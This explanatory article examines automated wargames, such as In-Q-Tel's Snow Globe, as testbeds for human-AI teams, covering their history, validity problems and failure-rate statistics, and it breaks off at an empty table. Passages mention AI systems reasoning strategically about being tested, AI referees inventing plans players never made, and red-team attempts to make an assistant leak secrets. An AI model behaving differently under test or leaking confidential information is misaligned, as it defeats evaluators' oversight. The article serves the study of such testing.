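# Automated Wargames as a Testbed for Human-AI Teams Before High-Stakes Use

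## Wargames, automated play and human-AI teams

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions in a simulated situation and face the consequences. In an automated wargame, software does some or all of the work that people would otherwise do, such as making one side's moves, deciding what happens next, writing the scenario or analysing the record afterwards. Armies have played wargames since the 1820s, and businesses, emergency services and humanitarian organisations play them too. More recently, wargames have also served as testbeds, which are artificial settings for trying out a tool or a way of working before real use. These wargames test human-AI teams, in which one or more people and one or more AI systems work on a shared task and succeed or fail together. The idea appeals most to intelligence services, military headquarters and crisis staffs, where mistakes are too serious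 for people to learn the new tools on the job.

### What happens in a wargame

Wargames can also be set outside war. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) uses the example of HAIWIRE, an exercise about how to respond when something goes wrong with an AI system. A small group draws an incident at random and says what it would do. The group must then respond to each inject, a new event that someone adds to the scenario during play. A full game takes twenty minutes or more.

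The other example is political and military. Two fictional Central Asian countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, both want control of a disputed province. The leader of each country states a plan without seeing the other's. A referee works out the combined result of the two plans, and the leaders plan again from the new situation.

Players make the decisions in such a game, and a referee adjudicates, which means deciding what happens as a result of their moves. Someone writes the scenario and its injects beforehand, and an analyst records what the players did and why, so that the organisation that paid for the game can learn from it. One person may do several of these jobs in a small game, but large games need many more staff. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* lists eleven roles and recommends at least one or two analysts for every team of players in games meant to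 produce analysis.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) distinguishes free adjudication, in which a referee relies on professional judgement, from rigid adjudication, in which the referee applies fixed rules and data. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules give a result that the referee may overrule. Players and referee can also agree on what would happen. The choice matters because referees have considerable power over the game. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a preprint on AI referees, takes up the wargaming scholar Stephen Downes-Martin's argument that the adjudicator is really the dominant player, because whoever decides how moves turn out controls the reality that everyone else sees.

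### Fixed moves and free play

Games also differ in what players are allowed to do. In a rigid game, players choose from a fixed list of moves, and the rules determine the result of each choice. In an open-ended game, players can attempt anything possible in real life by describing it in words. Many games mix the two, for instance by letting players propose any action but resolving combat with tables and dice.

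For most of the history of computing, only wargames with fixed moves could be automated. If a game has thirty possible moves, a programmer can write down the effect of each one and give the computer a rule for choosing among them. This doesn't work if Azuristan's leader offers to let a neutral country run the disputed province for ten years, because that move isn't on any list. A program would have to read the proposal, predict how Crimsonia and everyone else would react, and describe the result in words that the next player can answer, without any examples from that game to learn from. In Hogan and Brennen's view, this problem was intractable until large language models arrived.

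### From RAND's Cold War games to language models

The tension between rules and judgement goes back to the first modern wargames. The Prussian *Kriegsspiel* of the 1820s settled each clash with tables and dice. Epstein recounts that by the 1870s many umpires had turned to their own judgement because the rules were too slow.

In the mid-1950s, two divisions of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force, built rival versions of a "Cold War Game". In the mathematicians' version, which came first, players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with a simple economy of five commodities, under rules for trade, alliances, sabotage and war. A table fixed the effects of a hydrogen bomb. Under one entry, the target lost 50 per cent of its capital and 30 per cent each of its population and its military forces. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted political experts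 to help build the model but to keep their intuitions out of the play, and he compared the human player to an analogue computer. RAND's social scientists thought this absurd. They believed the mathematicians had merely hidden judgement in the choice of variables, an objection that applies to any automated game.

The social scientists played their own version four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Regional specialists played governments, making their moves in secret, and could try anything the referees did not rule out as unreasonable. A committee called "Nature" added events beyond any government's control, such as famines, popular unrest or the death of a leader, which served as injects. Three senior State Department officials joined the last round, and the thirteen players spent practically all their working time on it for a month.

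The mathematicians' game turned nuclear several times, once with hydrogen bombs among the first moves, while the social scientists' game never did. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of the two games, attributes the restraint to realism, which made players feel the weight of their decisions. This may be right, since participants did speak of a crushing sense of responsibility, but the games also differed in who played, what they could see of each other's moves and how long they had to talk, and there were too few rounds to separate these causes. Later evidence also points to realism but doesn't settle the question. Reid Pauly studied 26 games from 1958 to 1972 that followed the social scientists' model and found nuclear use in two of them. He also found that senior officials and strategists held back more than other players did, so part of the restraint may come from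 the choice of people.

Two of the social scientists, Goldhamer and Speier, already saw their game as a kind of testbed. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959), they listed testing strategy before it was tried in real events as one of the game's uses.

The RAND Strategy Assessment System automated the players in the 1980s. In 1978 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, had complained that strategists had two poor options. Games with human teams were rich in context, but nobody could rerun them with one thing changed, while computer models were repeatable but left out human behaviour. *The RAND Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) describes how RAND responded by replacing the human teams with decision models that followed rules of thumb.

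Shukiar (1985), in *Automated War Gaming*, explains how these players worked. One program represented the Soviet Union, another the United States and a third the remaining countries. At the top of each superpower's chain of command, a set of rules assessed the world situation, decided how far to escalate and selected a war plan. Before adopting the plan, the program ran the simulation several days ahead, once without the new plan and once with it, using its own, possibly mistaken, picture of the enemy. Analysts could also swap in different temperaments, nicknamed "Sams" and "Ivans". Sams, for example, might differ in whether they tried to avoid nuclear war at all costs. The rules were readable text that also ran as a program, as Schwabe (1985) points out in *Knowledge engineering for Rand Strategy Assessment Center military command level models*, so subject experts could inspect all this.

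The system could not devise new strategies. Its computer players were limited to those defined in the "analytic war plans" that RAND staff wrote in advance. If none of the plans fitted, Shukiar notes, the program ended the exercise with a message that no plan was suitable. People could step in at any level of command, but *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* (Bennett and Davis, 1984) listed the effective use of humans and machines together among the challenges that the prototype had revealed.

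A language model can read a plan in ordinary prose and write a plausible sequel, so it doesn't need a menu of options. Hogan and Brennen used Snow Globe, their software for text-only games, to have models play both leaders in the Azuristan crisis. Each model received a persona, a written description of whose outlook to adopt. As Azuristan's leader, a "dove" aimed to avoid war at all costs, while a "hawk" aimed to preserve the country's sovereignty even if that meant starting a war. These personas serve the same purpose as RAND's Sams and Ivans, but they are written in a sentence or two of English instead of a rulebook.

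NATO Allied Command Transformation requires a wargame to have human players and treats a run without them as computer-assisted analysis. Hogan and Brennen also acknowledge that a game with no human players is a simulation. The looser term "automated wargame" covers games with and without human players, so the first thing to check in any study of one is whether people took part. A thousand runs between two models can show what those models tend to do, but they give no direct evidence about how a person would act or use a model's advice.

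Jan Landsiedel, a wargaming specialist in the German armed forces' planning office, told Kayser-Bril in *Where the army does not use AI* that AI plays a very small part in wargames, limited to tasks such as steering individual units or analysing reports. Most games are still analogue, and digitising them is expensive because each one addresses a particular question.

### Three jobs for AI in a game

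The term "AI in wargaming" covers three jobs that have little in common. In one, an AI assistant advises a human player, who makes the decisions. Only this arrangement tests a human-AI team directly, because the team itself plays the game and observers can compare its results with those of players who have no assistant.

An AI player makes the moves of a side or a person in the game. It can be a useful opponent, available at any hour, and a staff that loses to it may learn something about its own plans. But when people play against the AI, or it replaces an absent person, the game tests how well it plays or how closely it resembles that person, and an AI that plays well may still give bad advice.

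The third job for AI is helping to run the game, as referee, scenario writer or analyst. Players may never deal with this AI, yet its rulings decide whether their plans succeed. Epstein measured how consistent such rulings are. AI judges ruled on 378 scripted player actions from nine runs of one exercise, then ruled on them again with the same die rolls. Judges that started from a rulebook figure they could adjust changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes the second time, while judges that set the difficulty of each action themselves changed 14 to 16 per cent. The experiment covered only one scenario and did not test whether the rulings were right. Even so, a team that wins narrowly under an AI referee that sets the difficulty itself might have lost if the same referee had ruled again.

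One game can combine these jobs. War Room's *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* describes a three-day exercise about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that a few seminars at the US Army War College played in academic year 2026. Students used a language model to help draft their plans, though they did most of the work by hand. The teaching staff used one to compare the two sides' plans, recommend an outcome and estimate losses, and had to correct its fabrications before the students saw the report. In the first trial, the staff gave the model no criteria for judging the plans, and it generated three of its own, including how well each side balanced risk against decisiveness. The staff called the game a success, but it is weak evidence about human-AI teams because War Room reports no comparison with students who planned without a model and no check on whether the staff refereed better with one.

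### Where a game sits among other tests

A game is one rung on a ladder of tests that an organisation can climb before it relies on an AI tool:

1. In an offline benchmark, developers give the AI system a fixed set of problems and score its answers. No user takes part.
2. In a game, people use the system on an invented problem that changes in response to what they decide.
3. In a live exercise, the real staff work with their real equipment and procedures, against a pretend enemy or emergency.
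4. The system then runs alongside real work without effect. It receives real cases and produces its advice, but nobody acts on it.
5. In limited use the advice counts, for a few cases or in a few places, with close supervision.

A higher rung can be less realistic in some respects. The fourth rung uses real cases, but nobody acts on the advice, so it reveals little about how people respond to advice. A game does show how people respond, although its cases are invented.

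Wargames and live exercises can inform each other. Between the world wars, the German army tried out ideas in map games and took the most promising into field exercises, where it used substitutes for equipment it was forbidden to own. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the US Navy of the same period used the Naval War College's game rules to improve the umpiring of exercises at sea, and used live trials of how accurately aircraft hit their targets to correct those rules. NATO Allied Command Transformation places wargames early in a programme of analysis and warns that they "are not validation tools by themselves".

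A result on any rung can mislead if it lacks one of three kinds of validity. Suppose planning staffs with an AI assistant win more games than staffs without one. Internal validity is the degree to which the assistant caused the better result, rather than some other difference between the groups, such as experience. Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures what it claims to measure, which here is good planning rather than a knack for writing plans that the referee likes. External validity is the degree to which the result holds in the real setting.

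The last of these is the hardest to establish from inside a game, and the evidence for it is often testimony. In the best-known example, Admiral Nimitz told the Naval War College in 1950 that everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks had come up in its games. He was speaking after a victory, to the institution that had run the games, and he did not say how many things had come up in them that never happened.

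## The case for testing in a game, and what its results can support

In December 2025 *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, carried an argument for trying out human-AI teams in automated wargames. It came from Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025), in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, who work for the CIA and for In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies and built the Snow Globe software. They had run a first game with six players that April, but the argument doesn't depend on how that game went. Its premises are:

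1. People learn to work well with an AI system by trial and error.
2. In some intelligence work, errors cost too much for people to learn that way.
3. In a wargame, errors cost almost nothing.
4. What people learn in the wargame carries over to the real work.

If all four are true, people in such work should make their first mistakes with an AI system in a wargame.

### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

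In support of the first premise, Brennan and colleagues point out that organisations are still learning how to divide work between people and AI, and that no ready-made solution exists. The premise is reasonable because somebody has to go first with a new tool, though trial and error isn't the only way to learn. An office can also copy another office's methods, or have its staff compare an assistant's answers with their own on old cases.

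The second premise applies to some tasks, such as warning a government that a neighbour is about to invade, but not to others, such as summarising a newspaper article for a colleague. The article adds that the intelligence services should not wait, because AI is changing quickly and the pressure to deploy it is strong. This strengthens the case for games, because if the tool is going into use anyway, it may otherwise not be tested at all.

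The third premise is much older than AI. War Room (2026) quotes a *Scientific American* correspondent who watched officers at the US Army War College in 1914 and reported that they played "to profit by the very mistakes made". *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the UK Ministry of Defence calling wargames "safe-to-fail environments". But if an office comes away from a game with too much confidence in its assistant, that error will do harm later, in real work.

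Brennan and colleagues never state the fourth premise outright. They come closest when they say that real life rarely follows predefined rules, so open-ended games can reflect its complexity more accurately. That is a good reason to prefer an open-ended game to one with a fixed list of moves, but it doesn't show that a few hours spent on a fictional crisis resemble an analyst's job closely enough for the lessons to transfer. The whole argument depends on this premise. If it were false and the first three were true, the games would be a cheap and safe way to learn, but the lessons would apply only to playing wargames with an AI assistant.

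The third and fourth premises are also in tension. Errors in a game have no real consequences, but this difference from the job may change how people behave.

Fabrication is another example. Brennan and colleagues regard a model's tendency to make things up as a benefit in wargames, because a game about invented countries needs plausible inventions. But an analyst writing about a real country needs a model that doesn't make things up. Players may get used to accepting convincing details that they ought to check at work. Observers will also struggle to tell whether players would have caught a false statement, since many details of an invented country are neither true nor false until someone makes them up.

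The AI's behaviour in the game may not carry over to real use either. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue that tests remain informative about deployment only if testers consider that AI systems could understand their circumstances and reason strategically.

The fourth premise has to be checked separately for each claim, because a game can resemble a job closely in some respects and hardly at all in others. A tester who wants to learn whether analysts can find the button that displays an assistant's sources needs the same screen and similar analysts, but the country can be invented. The game has to resemble the job much more closely if the tester wants to learn how often analysts will press that button during a real crisis.

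### What a game adds to a benchmark

An offline benchmark tests an AI without its users, so its score alone isn't enough to work out how well they will do together. Suppose an assistant answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. Its users fix five of the ten wrong answers, but they also distrust the assistant enough to overturn nine right ones. The team ends up with 86 right answers, fewer than the assistant alone. If the users overturn only two right answers, the team gets 93, although the assistant's benchmark score is still 90.

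Users also ask for things that a benchmark designer didn't expect. In a trial run before the April 2025 game, several players used a small language model like a search engine and grew frustrated when it failed. A fixed list of questions would not have revealed this, because its designer chooses the questions.

Games suit questions about how people arrive at a decision. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, describe wargames as a way to study human judgement in complex situations for which there is little real data. The extreme case is nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states, which has never happened. They think a game is arguably more realistic than a survey because players' decisions have consequences within the game. They suggest using games to study, for example, which sources of intelligence a player discounts. In a game where the team has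 an AI assistant, an observer could examine whether the team ignored a satellite photograph because the assistant's summary left it out.

The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* makes a similar case for experimental wargames about AI and nuclear weapons. It recommends that governments and funders pay for games in which researchers observe human-machine teams under pressure, while there is still time to change policy before a real crisis.

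### What a game saves compared with a live exercise

Live exercises and games both include the user, but a game can be cheap enough to repeat. An organisation can run the same scenario with and without the assistant, or with two different assistants, and change nothing else. If it runs the test only once, it cannot tell whether the team did well because of the assistant, the players or luck.

CSIS puts the cost of a typical analytical wargame for the US government at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, though it notes that nobody publishes clear accounts. Experts have to travel, and the best players are overbooked. CSIS proposes using AI to play absent officials and write scenarios, so a team could play several short games for the price of one that is "often too big to fail".

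Using several scenarios matters as much as running the game several times. According to CSIS, designers tend to choose the worst terrain and the most frightening enemy, which pushes players towards war before they have made a decision. An assistant that is good at listing military options would look very useful in such a game, but might look much less useful in a crisis that the players could settle by negotiating.

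AI doesn't always reduce the cost of a wargame. In *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk describe Global 21, the largest game the US Naval War College has ever held. More than 700 people took part over nine 20-hour days. The college used detailed simulations to help decide some outcomes and several AI tools to help analyse the play. These tools needed considerably more computing equipment, technical expertise, staff and floor space.

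A game with six people and a chat assistant is a far smaller undertaking. But it is cheap partly because it leaves out the rest of the headquarters, including the people who interrupt, the systems that don't share data and the superior who wants an answer in ten minutes. Each omission makes it harder to defend the claim that lessons from the game carry over to a real one.

Human players also limit how often a game can be repeated. Software can restart the same crisis a hundred times, but players who already know what happens on the second day no longer face the same problem. Repeating the test under the same conditions therefore requires new players, and CSIS notes that it is hard to get a general to give up even one day.

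### One failure and many successes

*Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) argues that open-ended wargames are useful for stress-testing AI systems that influence decisions, but that doing well in them doesn't give a system a safety case. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence others can check, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Matlin holds that no wargame involving language models should inform planning, policy or crisis response without a safety case, and that ordinary benchmarks can't supply one.

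A game can show that something can happen, but not that it rarely happens. The reason is partly logical. A single example proves that something can happen, but showing that it is rare requires knowing about all the occasions that nobody observed.

Suppose a team is planning the evacuation of an island. Its AI assistant invents a figure for the ferries' capacity, nobody checks it, and the team builds its plan around that figure. This proves that a competent team can let an invented figure through, even if the team was atypical and the next ten teams would have noticed.

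Even this conclusion needs a small part of the fourth premise, namely that the conditions that led to the failure could also occur at work. If the team skipped the check because the scenario contained no shipping register to check against, the game may have caused the failure. The organisers can find out by adding a register and running the scenario again. To estimate how often such failures happen at work, they would need a much closer match, with tasks, people and pressures occurring in the game in about the same proportions as in the job.

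### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose a game ends without a failure. Let *p* be the probability that consulting the assistant once leads to a failure. If consultations are independent, the probability of *n* consultations without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is 5 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, *n* trials without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty. Solving for *p* gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

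If six players consult an assistant 20 times each, there are 120 trials, and the bound on the failure rate is 3/120, or 2.5 per cent. A game with no failures therefore can't rule out a rate that would produce 100 failures a day in an office where 200 analysts each consult the assistant 20 times a day.

The real bound is looser, because one player's consultations are not independent: players tend to be consistent in whether they check sources. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of consultations per player and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between the results of any two consultations by the same player. With *m* = 20 and *ρ* = 0.2, the divisor is 4.8. The 120 consultations are then equivalent to 25 independent ones, and the bound rises to 3/25, or 12 per cent.

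| Assumption about one player's consultations | Effective number of trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (*ρ* = 0) | 120 | 2.5% |
| Somewhat alike (*ρ* = 0.2) | 25 | 12% |
| All alike (*ρ* = 1) | 6 | 39% |

(The last row uses the exact formula, since 3/*n* is a poor approximation for so few trials.)

The value of 0.2 is only an illustration. Testers cannot estimate the correlation from a game without failures, so they have to take it from other data or guess.

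Asking each player to consult the assistant more often adds little evidence. If the outcomes of one player's consultations have a correlation of 0.2, they are worth at most five independent trials, however many there are. Six players are therefore worth at most 30, and the upper bound on the failure rate can't fall below 10 per cent. Only adding players can lower it further. To show that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, the organisers would need about 3,000 effective trials. At 20 consultations per player, that means 720 players, or 120 games of six, without a single failure.

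The bound assumes that the observers notice every failure. If they notice only half, it roughly doubles. The bound also assumes that the six players are independent, although they all had the same model, scenario and referee. If the model is weak on a subject that the scenario never touches, adding players will not reveal it.

An organisation also can't make up for a shortage of people by letting the model play by itself thousands of times. Repeated runs of one model all have the same biases, according to League and Dawson in War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. Their small experiment also shows how much a failure rate can depend on the scenario. They had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. The players avoided war in two versions of the game, even after one country received new tactical nuclear weapons, but used nuclear weapons when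 League and Dawson told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms. A test limited to the first two versions would therefore have recorded no failures. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say that they can't be sure of the cause.

A single failure also gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. One failure in 120 independent trials is compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 22.

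Games are better at finding common failures than rare ones. If a failure occurs in 10 per cent of consultations, a game equivalent to 25 independent trials has about a 93 per cent chance of revealing it at least once. If it occurs in 1 per cent, the chance is about 22 per cent. A small game is therefore a sensible way to find problems that users would soon run into, but it is likely to miss a rare failure, even one that would eventually cause a disaster.

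### Which claims a game can support

An organisation considering an AI assistant will have several questions about it, and a game is better suited to answering some than others.

| Claim to test | What a game can contribute in principle | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People can use the tool | Direct observation of what players ask, misread and give up on | Whether it works on the office's own secure network |
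| It fits the workflow | A rehearsal of who consults the assistant, who checks it and who decides | The effect of interruptions, shift changes and other duties |
| Staff need certain training | A comparison of trained and untrained players on the same problem | Whether they still remember the training months later |
| The team can fail in a particular way | Proof from one example, if its cause could also arise at work | Failures for which the scenario gives no occasion |
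| The team fails no more than a certain share of the time | A loose upper bound for the game's own conditions | The rate on the real mix of cases |
| People behave a certain way under real stakes | Behaviour under time pressure and rivalry, and ideas about what to look for | The effect of real consequences |
| Trust and skill develop well over months | First impressions, or a few snapshots if the games recur | Records of everyday use |
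| The team copes with an opponent who adapts | A trial against people who know the tool and try to exploit it | What a real adversary finds with more time and money |
| The team still works after a model update | A set of scenarios to run again after each update | Whether the new model has weaknesses that the old scenarios miss |

A game's results best support conclusions about usability, because players in the game are using software to get something done. They support conclusions about workflow and training almost as well, provided that players do in the game roughly what they do at work. If the scenario puts six analysts around one table while the real team is spread over three buildings, the results will reveal little about how the team's work fits together.

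Trust is harder to test because it takes time to build. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it, may be mild on the first day, when everyone is curious and suspicious, and serious after three months of good advice. A game that lasts an afternoon can't cover those three months, but its players can already have used the assistant at work. An office could invite staff to a game before they receive the assistant, again after three months and again after six, and plant a mistake in the assistant's advice each time. The games would then measure the effect of everyday use between them.

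One clear advantage of a game over a benchmark is that the opponent can adapt, whereas a benchmark's questions don't change in response to the answers. The organisers can give the opposing players the same assistant and a few hours to learn its habits. If it always recommends negotiating first, they can use the delay to move their forces. A win for the opposing side would prove that the weakness exists, but a loss wouldn't rule one out, because other players, or the same players with more time, might find one.

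Model updates undermine a good record most directly. If the supplier replaces the model after 120 clean consultations, the count restarts at zero unless there is evidence that the two models behave alike. In-Q-Tel changed models between its trial run and its April game. An organisation's findings about its own people are likely to last longer. Analysts who never read past the first paragraph of one model's answers will probably do the same with the next model's.

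### Whether wargames yield knowledge at all

Some doubts about using games as tests apply to wargames in general and long predate language models. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006) calls wargaming a research method that can produce valid knowledge but also "valid-looking garbage". He thought gaming would have to become a profession before its results reliably deserved the confidence people already placed in them. CNA's *Wargame Pathologies* came out of a long discussion between that research organisation and the Naval War College, where Rubel worked, about how professional wargames go wrong.

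Better AI raised the question again. In 2023 the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, reviewed the use of AI in wargaming. It recommended research into what kind of knowledge wargames produce, so that designers could build AI tools that strengthen the results instead of making them more uncertain.

*Might wargaming be another instance where "Anything you can do, AI can do better"?* (Ellison and Shepherd, 2025), first prepared for a conference in September 2023, takes up that recommendation. Ellison and Shepherd describe a wargame as a thought experiment in which the players are immersed. Players build a mental model of the situation and make decisions based on it. An analyst wants to understand the mental model but sees only the decisions. Two players can make the same decision for different reasons, and the same player may decide differently on another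 day. Winning doesn't prove that a decision was good, especially if dice helped to settle the outcome. Ellison and Shepherd conclude that decisions only loosely indicate the thinking behind them.

A record of decisions doesn't show whether a player checked the assistant's advice before following it, which is a serious problem for anyone testing a human-AI team. Two players might both follow the advice and succeed, one after comparing it with two other sources and the other by clicking "accept" while tired. Their records would be the same, although an organisation would want to hire the first player and retrain the second.

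The best reply is to design the test so that checking the assistant's advice affects players' decisions. The organisers can put a false figure into the advice in half of the games. Players who check and players who don't will make the same decisions when the advice is sound, but many will decide differently when it is false. The log of what each player asked the assistant also captures some of the reasoning that an ordinary wargame doesn't record, and an interview afterwards can fill in more. None of this gives direct access to the analysts' mental models, but the organisation can learn whether they catch a false figure without it.

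Ellison and Shepherd also insist that a serious wargame needs rules that the players know in advance. Without them, they argue, the outcome depends on chance or the referee's whim, and players have less reason to make the best decisions they can. Brennan and colleagues, however, value open-ended games because life has no rulebook. Both have a point, because a game without fixed rules may be more like a crisis but a worse way to measure performance. Organisers can reduce the conflict by letting players try anything while telling them beforehand how the referee will judge it. They can also score the team's work separately from the game's outcome, for example by recording whether the team noticed the false figure, which does not depend on who won the war.

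Worman and Rooney, two political scientists at RAND, are more worried about checking the results. In their April 2025 Defense One article, *Should I use AI in my wargame?*, they ask how well people already understand a game's topic and whether designers can adapt an existing type of game or must invent one. They consider AI a fairly sound tool for familiar topics, because analysts can compare the results with what they know from other methods. They see the greatest danger when designers build a new kind of game for a poorly understood topic, and they fear a "mirage of knowledge" if AI also replaces human judgement there.

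A test of a human-AI team can easily end up in that position, because few people understand how analysts and language models work together, and a game with an AI referee is also new. Their argument therefore suggests a more cautious design than enthusiasts usually have in mind. The organisers could take a well-studied problem and a type of game they have used for years, keep the human referee, and make the AI assistant the only new element. Strange results would then have fewer possible explanations.

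Worman and Rooney also warn that anyone who replaces human players with AI may learn more about human-machine interaction than about the problem the game was meant to explore. That would be a fault in a study of the defence of Taiwan, but it is close to a recommendation for a study of human-AI teams, where the interaction is the subject. The objection still has some force if AI plays the enemy as well, because the team may then learn to deal with a machine opponent when at work it will face people.

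Other critics object specifically to AI players. Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat games between language models as wargames, because wargames exist to study human thinking. League and Dawson want to widen the definition to cover any decision-maker, partly because they expect human-AI teams to make more of the important decisions. This dispute matters very little for a test in which people play.

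In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that language models will ever run a matrix game as well as an expert. In a matrix game, players argue for what their actions should achieve and a referee judges the arguments. Cohen points out that people arrive with grudges and favourites, forget things and care about survival, which makes a game more like a real conflict. A language model has no such grudges, and it draws on more information than any official could remember. If a team with an AI assistant does well against such an opponent, the result may show only that the assistant is good at predicting another language model.

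Cohen's argument is a good reason to have people play the other side, but a much weaker objection to including the assistant. Cohen makes an exception for organisations that intend to hand strategic decisions to language models, and a human-AI team partly fits that description. The assistant should be in the game because the team will use it at work.

Several critics also object that wargames were never meant to produce numbers. Cohen describes good professional games as expensive, one-off research projects whose designers care more about how the players got to the end than about who won. A separate defence of wargaming in War on the Rocks compares the demand for data to criticising a historian for not using regression analysis, and warns that adding AI or simulations can create false precision. On this view, a percentage from six players is worse than no percentage, because someone will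 present it as more precise than it is.

The arithmetic above supports much of this. But an organisation choosing between two assistants, or deciding whether to buy one at all, needs some kind of comparison, and a vivid account of one afternoon's play can mislead people just as badly as a percentage. League and Dawson, by contrast, complain that most of the supposedly analytical wargames they have reviewed lacked enough control runs or a proper measure of statistical significance. They also warn that games give players a strong bias towards action. In a test of advice, that bias could make an assistant that sensibly recommends waiting seem useless.

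Cohen also asks whether anyone could trust a language model to keep a secret during a game. Organisers could partly test this by giving an assistant confidential information and having the other side try to extract it. A single leak would show that the assistant can be made to reveal secrets. If a hundred independent attempts all failed, that would be evidence that the leak rate is below about 3 per cent, but only for the tricks those players tried.

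## How an automated wargame works

What researchers can learn about a human-AI team from a game depends on how the software passes information between players and what it saves. Snow Globe is a good program to examine because In-Q-Tel released its code, and Hogan and Brennen explain the design. The program is simpler than its output suggests. It mostly selects which text to send to a language model or a person and where to put the reply.

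### The control, the players and the history

Snow Globe consists of software agents that receive a description of the situation and return a response. A player agent states what one participant does. A team agent represents a group that has to agree on a single answer. The control agent moderates the game, including by collecting and adjudicating the players' plans. A game usually has one control agent and any number of players and teams. A player can belong to several teams, and a team can contain other teams, as long as no team ends up inside itself.

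Language models write the text for the players and the control. A team agent only relays messages. It sends the situation to each team member, collects their answers and passes them to a designated leader, who combines them into one reply. The control handles that reply the same way as one from a single player.

A language model retains nothing between requests, so the software has to keep a record of the game. Snow Globe uses a history object, an ordered list of text entries, each labelled with the agent it belongs to. In the Azuristan crisis, the list would hold the scenario, then the two leaders' plans, then the control's account of what followed, and so on. The software includes this history in the prompt whenever an agent has to respond.

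Agents that share one history can't keep secrets from each other, so the organisers hide information by giving a player or team a separate history with some entries missing. If Azuristan's spies discover fuel trucks heading for the border, the discovery goes into Azuristan's history and the control's, but not into Crimsonia's. This is much safer than telling a model to ignore something it has read, because the model playing Crimsonia's leader can't act on a fact that was never in its prompt.

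Organisers can also hide information from one member of a human-AI team. For example, they could put the report about the trucks in the assistant's history but not the human's. They would then learn whether the assistant mentions the trucks and whether the human thinks to ask.

### How the model writes a player's move and its outcome

The prompt for an AI player contains the history, the persona and a question. The default question is "What action or actions do you take in response?", but the organisers can replace it with a more specific one. The persona affects what the player emphasises. In an information technology exercise that Hogan and Brennen built, a player with a "data scientist" persona was more likely to raise concerns about training data, while one with a "lawyer" persona was more likely to mention legal compliance.

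When all the plans are in, the control's model receives them with the instruction "Weave these plans into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month". The organisers can choose a different period. The model has to produce a believable result even if the plans conflict.

Important events in a real crisis are often unplanned. To introduce such events, as RAND's "Nature" committee did, Hogan and Brennen add the sentence "Include unexpected consequences." to the prompt.

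In their published example, Tyriana, a province of Azuristan where most people are ethnically Crimsonian, declares independence. Its leaders want to join Crimsonia and ask it for protection. Azuristan has ten nuclear weapons and Crimsonia has eight. Both leaders are doves in this run, so Azuristan's president offers talks and economic incentives, while Crimsonia's premier proposes mediation and avoids aggressive moves near the border. In the control's account, both plans go ahead, but several of Tyriana's leaders defect to Azuristan and ethnic tensions flare up in other parts of both countries, which neither leader had planned for.

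The control's most common adjudication errors are repeating itself from one move to the next and departing from the players' stated plans, usually by making up new ones. Made-up plans are a serious fault in a test of a human-AI team because the team's record then includes decisions the team never made.

Before play, the control can also expand a short prompt into a scenario, suggest who the key players are and write injects. After play, it can answer questions about the record, such as whether anyone consulted a lawyer.

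### Where people and their assistants sit

A person can take any player's seat by logging in to a web page with an ID number that the software assigns. In the version Hogan and Brennen first released, the upper box on the page shows the prompt that would otherwise have gone to the model, and the player types a reply in the lower box. A person can take the control's seat in the same way and act as referee. People write their answers at the same time, while AI players respond one after another to avoid overloading the computer.

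People and models receive the same prompt, so organisers can fill a seat with a person, a model, or a person who has an AI assistant. An organisation needs to test all three to find out whether its human-AI team does better than the person or the model alone.

Hogan and Brennen suggest adding assistants through a team agent that has AI members and a human leader. Every assistant responds to every situation, and the human reads all the answers before writing the team's reply. The assistants can have different personas or run on different models.

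In a later version, organisers list the players and their "advisors" in a settings file. IQT Labs' *Snow Globe*, the guide to that version, gives the example of a president of Azuristan who has a political, an economic and a military advisor. Only human players can have advisors, and according to the guide, more than a handful become unwieldy. In the CIA's April 2025 game, players asked their assistants their own questions in a chat.

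Organisers can measure how much players use the assistant by counting their questions, but only if players have to ask for advice. If advice arrives automatically, the number of consultations is the same for everyone. The drawback of giving advice only on request is that a player who never asks has no advice to accept or reject, so organisers can't measure how that player responds to it.

The advisers in the guide's example also have their own agendas. The political adviser wants the crisis to benefit the president's career, and the military adviser favours conflict if it is in Azuristan's interest. Testers could use these agendas to test whether people notice that advice is slanted.

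IQT Labs made the code read-only in March 2026, though anyone can still copy it. A later package, *Ice Orb*, is based on it.

### One turn and the record it leaves

In a hypothetical game, a civil servant plays the president of Azuristan and can question an AI military adviser. A model with the hawk persona plays Crimsonia's premier. The table shows one turn.

| Step | What the log can hold | What a tester can work out |
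|---|---|---|
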